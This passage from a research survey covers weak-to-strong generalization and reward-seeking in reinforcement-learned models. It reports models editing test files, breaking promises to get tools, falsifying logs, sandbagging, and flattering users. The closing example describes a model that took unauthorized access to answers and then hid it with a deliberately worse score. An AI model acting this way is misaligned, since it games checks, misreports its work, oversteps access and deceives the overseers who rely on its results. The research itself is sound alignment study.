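| Share of labels that are predictably wrong | Translator's cost per label (bits) | Labels that use up the lead | Mistakes among those labels |
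|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 789,000 | 790 |
| 1% | 0.081 | 111,000 | 1,110 |
| 10% | 0.469 | 19,200 | 1,920 |

More accurate labeling makes the world-state concept's lead last longer, but the number of mistakes needed to erase that lead changes much less than the error rate does. A large enough dataset will still contain that many mistakes. Christiano likewise concluded in 2021 that if people keep collecting data and keep making predictable mistakes, training ends with the human simulator, however good the inductive bias is.

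Random mistakes don't reduce the translator's advantage over the simulator. If labelers press the wrong key 1% of the time, neither rule can predict when, so both incur a loss of 0.081 bits per label and the translator keeps its 9,000-bit advantage. If half of the mistakes are random and half are predictable, that advantage shrinks by about 0.035 bits per label and disappears after about 254,000 labels.

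A network can also keep the translator and add a description of the labelers' mistakes. Suppose people miss thefts only when the lights are off, and describing this exception takes 300 bits. The amended translator fits every label, is still 8,700 bits shorter than the simulator, and answers honestly except when the lights are off. So if the labelers' mistakes follow a few simple patterns, training may produce a mostly honest reporter that repeats those mistakes. If the mistakes are many and varied, a model of the person who makes them may be shorter than a list of exceptions.

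### More careful labels

Christiano's remedy was the second, more careful labeling process from his two-headed training proposal. When it corrects a label from the simple process, the correction counts against any rule that copies that process. He thought relatively few corrections might be enough, perhaps one for every ten cases where both processes give the right answer. Some could come from hypothetical cases that a generative model produces to show the simple process failing.

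The careful process will make mistakes too. In one of Christiano's examples, a person counting the chairs in a room overlooks one that is hidden from view, and so do the people who later study the video. This does no harm if the model also fails to detect the chair, because an honest answer would then contain the same error. The labels therefore only have to avoid mistakes that the model can detect.

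Christiano would get closer to that standard by having people compare pairs of the model's answers and training only on the comparisons they are confident about. People could also ask the model why a label might be wrong, and would then only have to recognize a plausible explanation. He added that nobody should collect training data while a strong adversary is trying to fool the labelers. He had no complete proposal, and the standard gets stricter as models improve. A later model may easily detect a hidden chair that an earlier one did not, and the same label then starts to favor the simulator.

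### Weak models in place of people

Researchers can test how far a capable model copies its supervisor's mistakes by letting a weaker model play the supervisor. In the first large study of this kind, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, fine-tuned a small language model on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned a much larger model, the student, on these imperfect labels. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling. Their measure is the performance gap recovered:

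PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

In one experiment, the supervisor was AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that gets 56.6% of the test images right. A classifier built on a stronger vision model reached 64.2% when it learned from AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when it learned from correct ones. With AlexNet's labels, it therefore recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 points between AlexNet's accuracy and its own accuracy with correct labels, a PGR of about 42%. If it had imitated AlexNet perfectly, its PGR would have been zero.

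Their main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family and three kinds of task.

| Task | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning | Effect of a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students | PGR rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, but sometimes above 40% when the two models are close in size | PGR falls |
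| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | Usually about 10%, and almost never above 20% | Little improvement |

In nearly every case, the student did better than the model that labeled its training data. EleutherAI, a research group that works with open models, repeated the language experiments with an 8-billion-parameter student and a half-billion-parameter supervisor. The student beat its supervisor on all 21 datasets where the models' scores left room for a difference. In EleutherAI's Bayesian description, the weak labels are better evidence for the supervisor's rules of thumb than for the truth, but the student starts with a higher prior on the truth. In the invented example above, this corresponds to the period before the translator's lead runs out.

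The chatbot task doesn't fit the contrast between fact and appearance, because its "correct" labels are people's preferences. The student's low score means it did not recover those preferences well from a weak model's predictions of them.

### Signs of imitation

With unlimited data, a student that fits the weak labels should eventually imitate its supervisor perfectly. Burns and colleagues saw this imitation begin. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then started to fall well before the end of its first pass through the training data. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the performance gap recovered (PGR) by about 15 percentage points on the language tasks and 5 on the chatbot task, but finding that moment requires correct labels.

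The students also agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. If a supervisor is right 70% of the time and the student agrees with it 85% of the time, they must share a wrong answer in at least 15% of cases.

Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues suggest that the errors of other, smaller models are hard for pretrained models to fit, at least when fine-tuned on limited data. Adding a loss term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the label, reduced the copying further. With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, the term raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. EleutherAI found only weak evidence that the term helps at the smaller scale it studied. The other methods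 it tried, such as retraining a fresh student on the first student's answers, didn't consistently help.

### When the supervisor is easy to copy

Burns and colleagues then varied how easy the errors were to imitate. They took a language model's activations on science questions and trained a supervisor that could use only some of the features in them. The student could use all the features, so it could reproduce the supervisor's answers exactly, and it ended up hardly more accurate than the supervisor. When the researchers instead used equally inaccurate labels with random errors, the student was much more accurate than its labels.

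A third version combined both kinds of error by adding random flips to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 features. The student's accuracy came close to that of the supervisor's labels before the flips. The student had learned the predictable errors but not the random ones, as the comparison in bits would suggest.

In the most extreme test, on the language tasks, Burns and colleagues added the supervisor's label to every prompt, so the student could imitate it by reading one word. The average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002, or from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence term. A predictor that already has a variable for what people believe about the diamond could similarly imitate their labels by reading that variable.

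With the same number of wrong labels, the student learned the errors much faster when they were on the longest prompts than when they came from a weak model. Errors based on prompt length follow a simple rule, like the exception for thefts in the dark.

### Concept salience

Burns and colleagues propose that the students did so well because many of the concepts they needed were already salient, meaning prominent and easy to use inside the network. If so, fine-tuning on imperfect labels only has to pick out the right concept, not teach it.

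They measured one aspect of salience with linear probes on the student's final activations. On a subset of the language tasks, probes trained with correct labels were right 72% of the time on average, compared with 82% for a model fine-tuned on correct labels. When they first fine-tuned the student on weak labels and then trained a new probe on correct ones, the probe was right 78% of the time. Training on partly wrong labels had made the correct answers easier to read from the activations, even though the student's answers were less accurate than the probe's. A reporter that learned from mistaken labels could likewise answer wrongly while its activations represented the fact more clearly than they did before training.

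Training can also increase salience without labels. Before the chatbot task, Burns and colleagues trained the student to predict the text of the conversations, without showing it which answers people had preferred. This raised the PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points.

The same mechanism could make the human-appearance concept salient. Burns and colleagues leave open how to define salience, and they probed only for the correct answer. A probe for the supervisor's answer would have shown whether that concept became easier to read too, and by how much.

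### Which errors a student inherits

Later theory explains why some errors carry over to the student and others don't. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, study students that can represent only certain functions and that learn the closest one to their labels. The supervisor's error then has a part *a* that the student can represent and a part *b* that it can't. In squared error,

supervisor's error = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖²

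student's error = A + ‖a‖²

where A is the error the student would make even with correct labels. The student inherits all of *a* and filters out all of *b*. In one of their examples, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in two different worlds. The student's error is 3 in one world and 6 in the other, depending only on whether the larger part of the error is something the student can represent.

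*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) traces the errors a strong model inherits from a weak model's labels to the relation between the two models' representations. These errors lie in directions that the strong model represents well and the weak model doesn't.

For the vault, this suggests that a network with no model of how people get fooled would filter out the labelers' mistakes, while a network that models people well could reproduce them. The 2023 experiments showed the opposite trend, with larger students copying fewer errors. Both could be true, because a larger language model may be much better at predicting people but no better at predicting the quirks of a smaller language model. But the formulas apply to linear learners, and fine-tuning a whole network can change what it represents.

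Li and Cai also prove that unlabeled data can't always show whether a supervisor is worth learning from. Their example has two possible worlds that match in everything a researcher can observe without correct labels, including the supervisors' answers. Learning from the first supervisor makes the student's squared error 1 higher than the supervisor's in one world and 3 lower in the other. A few correct labels can show which world is the real one. In the vault example, those labels would have to come from cases that reveal the relevant mistake.

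The amount of training also matters. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, derive limits on the student's error and conclude that too much optimization can make the student rely too heavily on weak labels. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, consider a student with the same capacity and training method as its supervisor. The student does better than the supervisor only if the number of weak labels falls within certain limits, because with too few it learns too little, and with too many it in many cases learns the supervisor's errors. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite a large study of language models by Busbridge and colleagues, in which adding more labels from the weaker model eventually removed the student's advantage. They also consider a second setting,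 where the student's size is the tighter constraint and more labels help.

### Eliciting a concept the model already has

Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that weak labels can bring out latent knowledge in a two-layer network. This student network has to find the one direction in its input space that determines the reward for a task, and pretraining has already narrowed the search to a subspace of s dimensions. If the weak supervisor has nearly found the direction, the student can find it in about s^1.5 training steps, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For s = 100, that is on the order of 1,000 steps, regardless of how many dimensions the full input has. Under further conditions, the student also keeps what it had learned about other tasks, while a more standard kind of fine-tuning can erase features similar to the new one.

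The proof guarantees accuracy only up to some minimum error, which depends partly on the weak model's own error. It also assumes that the weak model's error is small and that its outputs point almost exactly at the right feature. In the vault, the labels fit a second concept, human opinion, at least as well as they fit the fact. Awano and Suzuki's model has no competing concept, so it shows that weak labels can elicit a concept the network already has, but not which of two concepts they would elicit.

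A rival of this sort does appear in work on spurious correlations, which are cues that usually accompany the right answer without determining it. A standard example is a classifier that recognizes cows by the grass behind them and fails when a cow stands in a desert. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) call unusual cases like the desert cow a minority group. They compare the group's share of the supervisor's training data with its share of the examples the supervisor labels for the student.

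If the two shares are equal, the theory predicts that the student outperforms the supervisor once it has enough labels. If they differ, the student may not outperform the supervisor even with unlimited labels, and its advantage tends to shrink with the square of the difference. That square is 36 times as large for shares of 5% and 35% as for shares of 5% and 10%. Experiments on image datasets support the theory.

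A diamond's appearance is also a cue that usually accompanies a real diamond. People learn to judge where tampering is rare. If they then label plans from a system that tampers often, they are in the unfavorable case. Liu and colleagues' remedy is to retrain the student on the examples it is most confident about, which consistently helped in their experiments. It might not help if the student is as confident about a perfect fake as about a real diamond.

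### Removing the bad labels

Another approach is to identify the wrong labels and discard them. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, do this with a small network that uses the supervisor's activations to estimate whether each of its answers is right. They train this network on questions with known answers, apply it to new questions, and give the student only the most trusted labels. This filtering plays a role similar to Christiano's careful labeling process.

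In one test, a supervisor that was right 52.6% of the time on general-knowledge questions labeled data for a 14-billion-parameter student. The student scored 79.4% without this training, 86.0% after training on a random selection of the supervisor's labels, 87.1% after training on those estimated to be trustworthy, and 87.0% after training on correct labels. Across eight combinations of supervisor and student, the trusted labels did about as well as correct ones in five, better in one and worse in two. The trust estimates became less reliable when the researchers applied them to a different kind of task.

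Nobody can read human labelers' activations in this way, so a trust function for people would need other evidence. It would also have to learn from examples where somebody knows the right answer. If none of those examples includes a camera image that misleads everyone, the training data gives no basis for rating the label as unreliable in such a case.

Discarding labels can also leave a student with mostly easy questions. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) reports that simple filtering can lower the quality of the remaining questions and lead to weak results on hard ones. Burns and colleagues had seen a similar problem with labels that were all correct. Models fine-tuned on easy chess puzzles improved on average, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better than they had without fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse.

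A high score on one benchmark may not carry over to other settings either. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two people spent seven days on existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 with small open models. Claude agents then reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. Anthropic also reported that the agents exploited flaws in the scoring in ways it had not anticipated. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the gains vanished in production. The agents could improve their methods by checking them against known answers, but nobody would have such answers for questions beyond human knowledge.

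### Telling the model how reliable its grader is

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (August 2026) keeps the flawed labels but tells the model about their flaws by adding a description of the grader to each prompt. It argues that training may average out scattered errors but will fit a systematic one, such as sycophancy (the habit of agreeing with the user), if a simple rule accounts for it. The description lets the model attribute such errors to the grader. If the translator can predict the mistakes from the description, it no longer needs extra bits to account for them.

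In the arithmetic test described earlier, the method failed in three of nine training runs. The runs differed only in their random seeds, so anyone using the method would have to test each trained model to find out whether it had worked.

A second experiment used political articles. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model only on slanted writing and labeled each article with its slant, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. They then asked for articles under the label "unbiased", which had never appeared in training. An AI judge rated 64.8% of the results even-handed, compared with 49.8% when training included no labels and 49.4% when the labels were shuffled. The original model had scored 82.0% before this training, so the labels prevented a little less than half of the drop. The judge was closely related to the model that wrote the training articles, which may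 have affected the ratings.

The training articles in the political test were slanted in both directions, so an unbiased article fell somewhere between the examples the model had seen. The vault lacks this advantage, because people who watch a perfectly faked video all err in the same direction.

### Do weak models make the same mistakes as people?

Burns and colleagues warn that their results may be too optimistic. A model pretrained on human writing gets a lot of practice predicting what people think and say, but little or none predicting what a smaller language model would answer. Copying a human supervisor may therefore be much easier than copying a weak model. If so, larger models could become more likely to copy their supervisors' errors. As a partial check, the researchers suggest testing whether labels from third-grade children produce similar results.

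The student may also already share the human's mistake. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) explains that a student with 60% accuracy could learn from a supervisor with 70% accuracy and reach 75% because the two know different things. But if a language model has learned a popular misconception from human text and the labeler holds the same belief, the model has no knowledge that would counter the labeler's mistake.

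A second difference is that pretraining text contains questions much like those in the language datasets, along with correct human answers, but has no such examples for facts that no human knows. A student may therefore need little help to answer the dataset questions correctly. The image experiment is reassuring on this point, because the stronger vision model recovered about 42% of the gap even though it had never seen a class label before it learned from AlexNet's.

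"Human error" covers several kinds of mistake, and each has a different counterpart in the 2023 experiments.

| Mistake by a labeler | Can a capable model predict it? | Closest experiment | Result for the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing the wrong key | No | Randomly flipped labels | Much more accurate than its labels |
| A simple habit, such as favoring long answers | Easily | Wrong labels on the longest prompts | Learned the errors quickly |
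| Believing a convincing fake | Yes, if it knows what the labeler can see | Supervisor's verdict written in the prompt | Almost no better than the supervisor |

An ordinary weak model's errors fall between random flips and a simple systematic pattern, so the encouraging average results are least informative about a labeler who believes a fake. The experiment with the verdict in the prompt may be too pessimistic, though, because a real predictor would have to infer a person's opinion instead of reading it. It is unknown how hard that is compared with reporting the fact, and the arguments about error-free labels leave the same question open. Mistakes in the labels add a steady pressure toward the human simulator that grows with the amount of data.

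## What reinforcement learning does to frontier models

Besides training on fixed labels, developers train frontier models, the most capable ones, by reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely. Researchers call a model trained this way a policy because it chooses what to do. Nobody has to write a correct answer, so developers can use tasks whose solutions are easier to check than to produce, such as repairing a large program.

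This brings back the choice between two rules. A policy can learn to do the task or to do whatever the grader scores highly, and wherever the grader is right, both earn the same reward. But the tie is less stable than with fixed labels, because the policy generates its own training examples. Suppose it can solve 60% of its coding tasks, and a faked solution to any of the others passes the grader's tests half the time. If the policy admits failure on those others, its average reward is 0.6. If it fakes them, the average is

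0.6 + 0.4 · 0.5 = 0.8

Once the policy stumbles on a fake that works, training reinforces it. If it never tries one, the tie remains.

The analogy with the vault is loose in three ways. First, the grader may be a program, such as a set of tests that run the submitted code. A program has no beliefs for a human-appearance concept to track, so the nearest equivalent is a concept of what the grader will accept. Second, a policy is not a reporter, so it might cheat on a task and still answer truthfully when asked what it did. Third, what a grader rewards is itself a fact about the world, so a policy that aims at reward needs an accurate world-state concept of its grader.

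### Human approval as the reward

The analogy is closest when the scores come from people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the policy trains on the reward model's scores. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found sycophancy in five AI assistants, and found that both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with the user to a correct one.

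In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback makes models more convincing without making them more correct. Their models answered questions about long passages and wrote programs, and people had only a few minutes to check each answer. After training, people approved more answers, but the models were no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the passages and 18 on the programs. Some answers cited invented evidence, and some programs were harder to read but passed the simple tests people tried.

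Nobody had instructed these models to mislead. But the result doesn't show that they represented what the evaluators would believe, because training could have favored a persuasive style even without that representation.

The incentive remained in the training of later models. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users excessively. The company partly blamed a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. Later that year, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* reported that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. Participants in the paper's experiments rated the sycophantic answers as better and trusted the sycophantic model more.

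### Planting opposite beliefs about a grader

You can't tell from a good score whether a policy follows the task or the grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore changed what models believed about the grader and checked whether their behavior changed too. The researchers work at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. They call a model reward-seeking if it has some internal representation of its grader and adjusts its behavior to suit what it thinks will score well, and they treat this as a matter of degree. A model can earn a lot of reward without being reward-seeking, since one that skips difficult tests out of habit may score well without representing a grader at all.

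In evaluation-conditioned training, the prompt describes the grader. This works poorly as a measurement because a capable model may recognize the description as a test. In one transcript, a model chose to side with the user because it predicted that graders would reward this.

Højmark and colleagues instead trained the belief into the model's parameters. They fine-tuned models on thousands of invented documents, such as style guides and meeting transcripts, written as though some claim about the grader were true. The documents describe what the grader rewards but never show a model acting on it, because the fine-tuned model could imitate that behavior.

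Planting a single belief in a model gave misleading results. The researchers trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about a fictional EU law that required a certain coding style. The model inferred that the leadership must support the law and adopted the style. To rule out such inferences, the final method uses two authorities that disagree with each other.

In Python, a programmer can build a list in one line, with a "comprehension", or item by item, with a loop. One copy of a model learns that the grader rewards comprehensions and that users prefer loops. A second copy learns the reverse. If *f* is the use of comprehensions, ¬*f* the use of loops, G the grader and D the opposing authority, then

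grader gap = rate of *f* (G prefers *f*, D prefers ¬*f*) − rate of *f* (G prefers ¬*f*, D prefers *f*)

The table works this out for some invented models.

| What the model follows | Comprehensions when the grader prefers them | Comprehensions when users prefer them | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grader | 90% | 20% | +70 points |
| Users | 20% | 90% | −70 points |
| Its own habit | 60% | 60% | 0 |

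Many of the comparisons use log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), instead of the rate p, because percentage points can make a large change near 0% or 100% look small. For example, a rise from 46% to 54% and a rise from 90% to 98% are both 8 percentage points, but the first is 0.32 in log-odds and the second is 1.69.

### The gap over o3's training

The main results concern o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. Højmark and colleagues took four checkpoints, copies saved at different times, from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three coding-style choices with no right answer, six pairings of four authorities (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and the fictional EU law), and the two directions of each contrast.

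Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favor grew from the early to the late checkpoint against all three opponents, with an estimated probability of growth that rounded to 1.000 each time. The gaps in the pairings without the grader changed much less. Their probabilities of growth were 0.62, 0.84 and 0.98, so the last gap likely grew, though not necessarily by much. RL therefore seems to have made the model more responsive to graders in particular rather than to authorities in general.

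The growth was clear on short Python problems. But on a coding task that included a moral dilemma, the grader was more likely to have declined relative to users than to have gained (the probability of a gain was 0.17).

The trend might instead arise because later checkpoints reason about the documents more. On ten of the tests, among the fifth of responses with the longest reasoning, the share that mentioned the planted preferences rose from about 1% to 11%. When the researchers kept only responses in which the model recalled a preference correctly, the average gap still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997 against each opponent. This check relies on little data, because the filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's responses on each of those ten tests. The trend also held among responses of similar length. The researchers haven't yet tested the grader against Python's official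 style guide, which would show whether the late checkpoint favors anything closely associated with programming.

On the four original tests, the models' written reasoning mentioned the grader's preferences far more often than anyone else's, although the models could usually state both the grader's and the user's preferences when asked directly. In many responses, the model may have considered only the grader's preference, without knowingly overruling a user. Thinking of the grader first is arguably part of reward-seeking, but it is a less serious fault than weighing both preferences and choosing the grader's.

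### Broken promises

Quotation marks and loops don't matter much, so Højmark and colleagues also planted beliefs about honesty. In one test, the model needs a file-editing tool to finish a coding task, but a supervisor grants access to it only if the model promises never to use it. The table shows how often the model made the promise and then broke it.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Grader gap | Gap in log-odds |
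|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint kept its promise most often when the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. It broke the promise about as often before it saw any documents as it did in the 87% condition, so learning that the grader rewards finishing the task changed little, but learning that the grader rewards honesty made it behave much better.

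Both sets of documents lowered the early checkpoint's rate well below its original level. The researchers suspect that so much text about honesty made honesty more prominent in general. This is one reason to compare the two conditions with each other rather than with the original model. In a second test, where the model could avoid penalties by falsifying regulatory reports, the gap between the conditions was again small early and large late.

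The choice is sometimes explicit in the reasoning. In a transcript the researchers chose as an example, the late checkpoint writes that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a serious failure. It raises the option of admitting that it can't finish, adds that the tests would then fail, and ends with a plan to make the promise and break it.

### Models with a known history

Nobody knew in advance what o3 was following, so Højmark and colleagues also tried the method on models where they had a good idea of the answer. Redwood Research supplied two models it had trained by RL to pass coding tests. Both had learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problem. This is reward hacking, or getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend.

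| Model | Average grader gap before reward-hacking training | After |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot AI | 2 points | 15 points |

These figures are for comprehensions on short Python problems, averaged over the grader's three opponents. The difference between the models fits Redwood's impression that gpt-oss-120b had absorbed the training more strongly. The planted documents never mention test files, so the training seems to have taught something broader than one trick. But on the test with the promise, Kimi's gaps were small or negative and very uncertain, partly because it almost never used one of the coding styles.

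For a second check, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method correctly identified all three on short Python problems. But on the other three tests, the version trained to please users slightly favored the grader over users, on average. The researchers attribute this to the version itself, which had learned its role less well than the others and started from a model that already leaned toward the grader. The method could also be somewhat biased toward the grader, for instance because the documents about graders are more believable.

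Changes in the gap are therefore better evidence than its size, because a fixed bias would affect the early and late checkpoints equally and cancel out. Some bias would remain if later checkpoints found documents about users or leadership less believable than earlier ones did, so the researchers asked both checkpoints to rate the documents' realism. The late checkpoint gave slightly lower ratings to documents about every authority, with no sign that it favored those about the grader.

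The method worked only after the researchers extensively adjusted the documents and training. If it showed no gap in a new model, it would be unclear whether the model was free of reward-seeking or the documents had failed. The evidence for a rise during ordinary RL comes from a single training run.

### Reasoning about graders

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, an earlier study published by OpenAI in March 2026, examined o3's chain of thought, the reasoning the model produces before it answers. In it, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya define metagaming as reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario the task describes. For example, a model asked to fix a program might reason about whether hidden tests will run afterward.

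Over the same capabilities training, the model remarked more often that it was in an alignment test, although it had not trained on alignment tasks. The share of its responses to alignment tests that included this remark rose from 2% to 20.6%. The share stayed at zero on capability tests, but the broader category of metagaming increased on both kinds of test. Longer reasoning doesn't fully explain the increase, which also appeared in a test where the reasoning's length hardly changed. The model also searched more often for the files used to grade it.

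A test's incentives affected how often the model reasoned about the evaluation. This reasoning became much more common over training in a version where the model learns that a score above some threshold will stop its deployment, but not in a version where a score *below* the threshold will stop it.

Metagaming didn't reliably coincide with bad behavior. In a test where the model could give a safety board false copies of its survey answers, reasoning about oversight increased, but the rate of misbehavior ended close to its starting level. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found no sign that the model had adopted a villainous persona, and successful reward hacking remained very rare in this part of training.

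They also compared the late checkpoint with the released o3, which had also received safety training. Two tests had figures for both metagaming and misaligned actions. Both rose on one test and both fell on the other.

| Test | Metagaming, end of capabilities training | Metagaming, released o3 | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% | No figures given |
| Deliberately scoring low to avoid a penalty | 23.5% | 54.5% | Rose from 1.7% to 10.8% |
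| Falsifying a log | 54.9% | 2.7% | Fell from 95.2% to 0.7% |

Safety training almost eliminated the falsified logs, so the late checkpoint's behavior is a poor guide to how the finished model behaves. Metagaming on that test also fell, but Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had come to behave well for better reasons or had stopped writing down its reasoning about graders. In real use, they confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of sampled conversations with OpenAI's internal coding agent and 0.03% of ChatGPT's turns.

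*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reduces the conflict to a choice between odd and even numbers. The instructions call for one kind, and a separate field contains a hint that the other earns reward. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than either the early checkpoint or the released o3. It did not follow the hint when the field had a name like "cost" or "loss", so it was responding to the hint's meaning, not just its presence. It still sometimes followed the hint when told that doing so would be misaligned, and even when warned that a person would review its reasoning. In some responses, it concluded that the warning was a bluff.

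### Grader awareness inside Claude models

A model can also represent its grader without mentioning it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes a search for this in the models' activations, using a tool that turns activations into written descriptions, with probes to confirm the findings. Unspoken awareness of a grader was common in some training environments, particularly coding environments where the grader was easy to exploit. It usually looked like a passive expectation of being graded, but sometimes the model seemed to be deliberately trying to satisfy the grader.

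Anthropic then weakened the internal representation of the grader while the model worked. Three habits that graders seemed to encourage became less common, and the reward for behavior fell, so the representation was affecting what the model did. But the effects were mostly superficial, such as changes in style and presentation. Anthropic saw no serious increase in misaligned tendencies, which is some evidence against the idea that the model behaves well only because it thinks somebody is grading it.

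The representation was also less active in deployment than in the relevant training environments. When Anthropic made training environments look more like real use, some of the habits changed considerably, but grader awareness fell modestly at most, so something besides grader awareness must have contributed to those habits.

An earlier card, for Claude Opus 4.8, reports signs of unspoken grader awareness in about 5% of sampled RL episodes. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026), a shorter account of the OpenAI and Apollo study, cites these findings as consistent with its own but points out that being aware of a grader is not the same as seeking reward.

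### Disputes over the interpretation

One critic of the definition of metagaming argues that a prompt doesn't come with a boundary between what is inside and outside its story. Someone who writes a coding task may or may not expect the model to think about how its work will be judged. The model can only work this out by reasoning about the writer, which itself counts as metagaming. The critic's main example is a question that explicitly asks the model whether a text is part of its developers' oversight. It is hard to see how a model could answer without reasoning about oversight.

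The reply was that the concept does need a better definition, but that many cases are clear, such as a model deciding not to cheat because a monitor might catch it. According to the study, metagaming does no harm in itself. The objection mostly affects the rates, which depend on what a judge counts as metagaming. It matters less for the contrastive method, which measures a change in behavior without requiring anyone to classify the reasoning.

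The same critic is puzzled that these models are so useful. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation by the testing group METR, which detected cheating at a higher rate in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. Yet the critic uses that model almost daily and hardly ever sees it cheat. On this view, models pursue reward flexibly in situations that resemble graded tasks and behave differently elsewhere. The annoying habits that remain in everyday use, such as stock phrases, are fixed reflexes that persist even when they displease the user. A defender of the studies replied that others regularly see reward hacking in ordinary coding work. The defender also argued that the contrastive results show models adapting to what they believe a grader wants, which the critic accepts.

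This disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Højmark and colleagues also treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a given kind of situation. They measured it mostly on short programming tasks, where RL pressure is strong, so their results provide little evidence about ordinary conversation.

Another dispute is whether a model wants reward for its own sake or for some further purpose, such as avoiding modification. In the discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, one commenter argued that a model with long-term plans would not give itself away over a trivial number game, so the late checkpoint probably just wants reward in the current task. The reply was that this checkpoint had not yet been through safety training and had no reason to think that obvious cheating would have bad consequences for it. Its reasoning was also so convoluted that it supported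 almost any interpretation. The contrastive method can't distinguish the two motives either, because both produce the same gap.

### Whose preference, or which fact?

The grader gap measures a disposition, and it is good evidence that capabilities training strengthened that disposition in o3. It doesn't show which concept a network uses to judge whether something is true. In the tests with quotation marks and loops, the two authorities require different things, so there is no fact for the grader to be wrong about. In the test with the promise, the model correctly represents that it made a promise and is breaking it, so it isn't mistaken about anything.

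A human simulator reports that the diamond is safe because a person would think so, and it might do this even if it isn't seeking reward. A reward-seeking policy could represent the diamond's location very accurately and use that to work out when a false report would pass. These two failures call for different remedies. For example, probes for truth might expose the reward-seeking policy's knowledge, but they wouldn't change its goal.

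An incident in Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview illustrates the combination. A model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". To do that, it had to represent both the right answer and what an observer would conclude from seeing it, and it chose what to submit based on the observer's likely conclusion.
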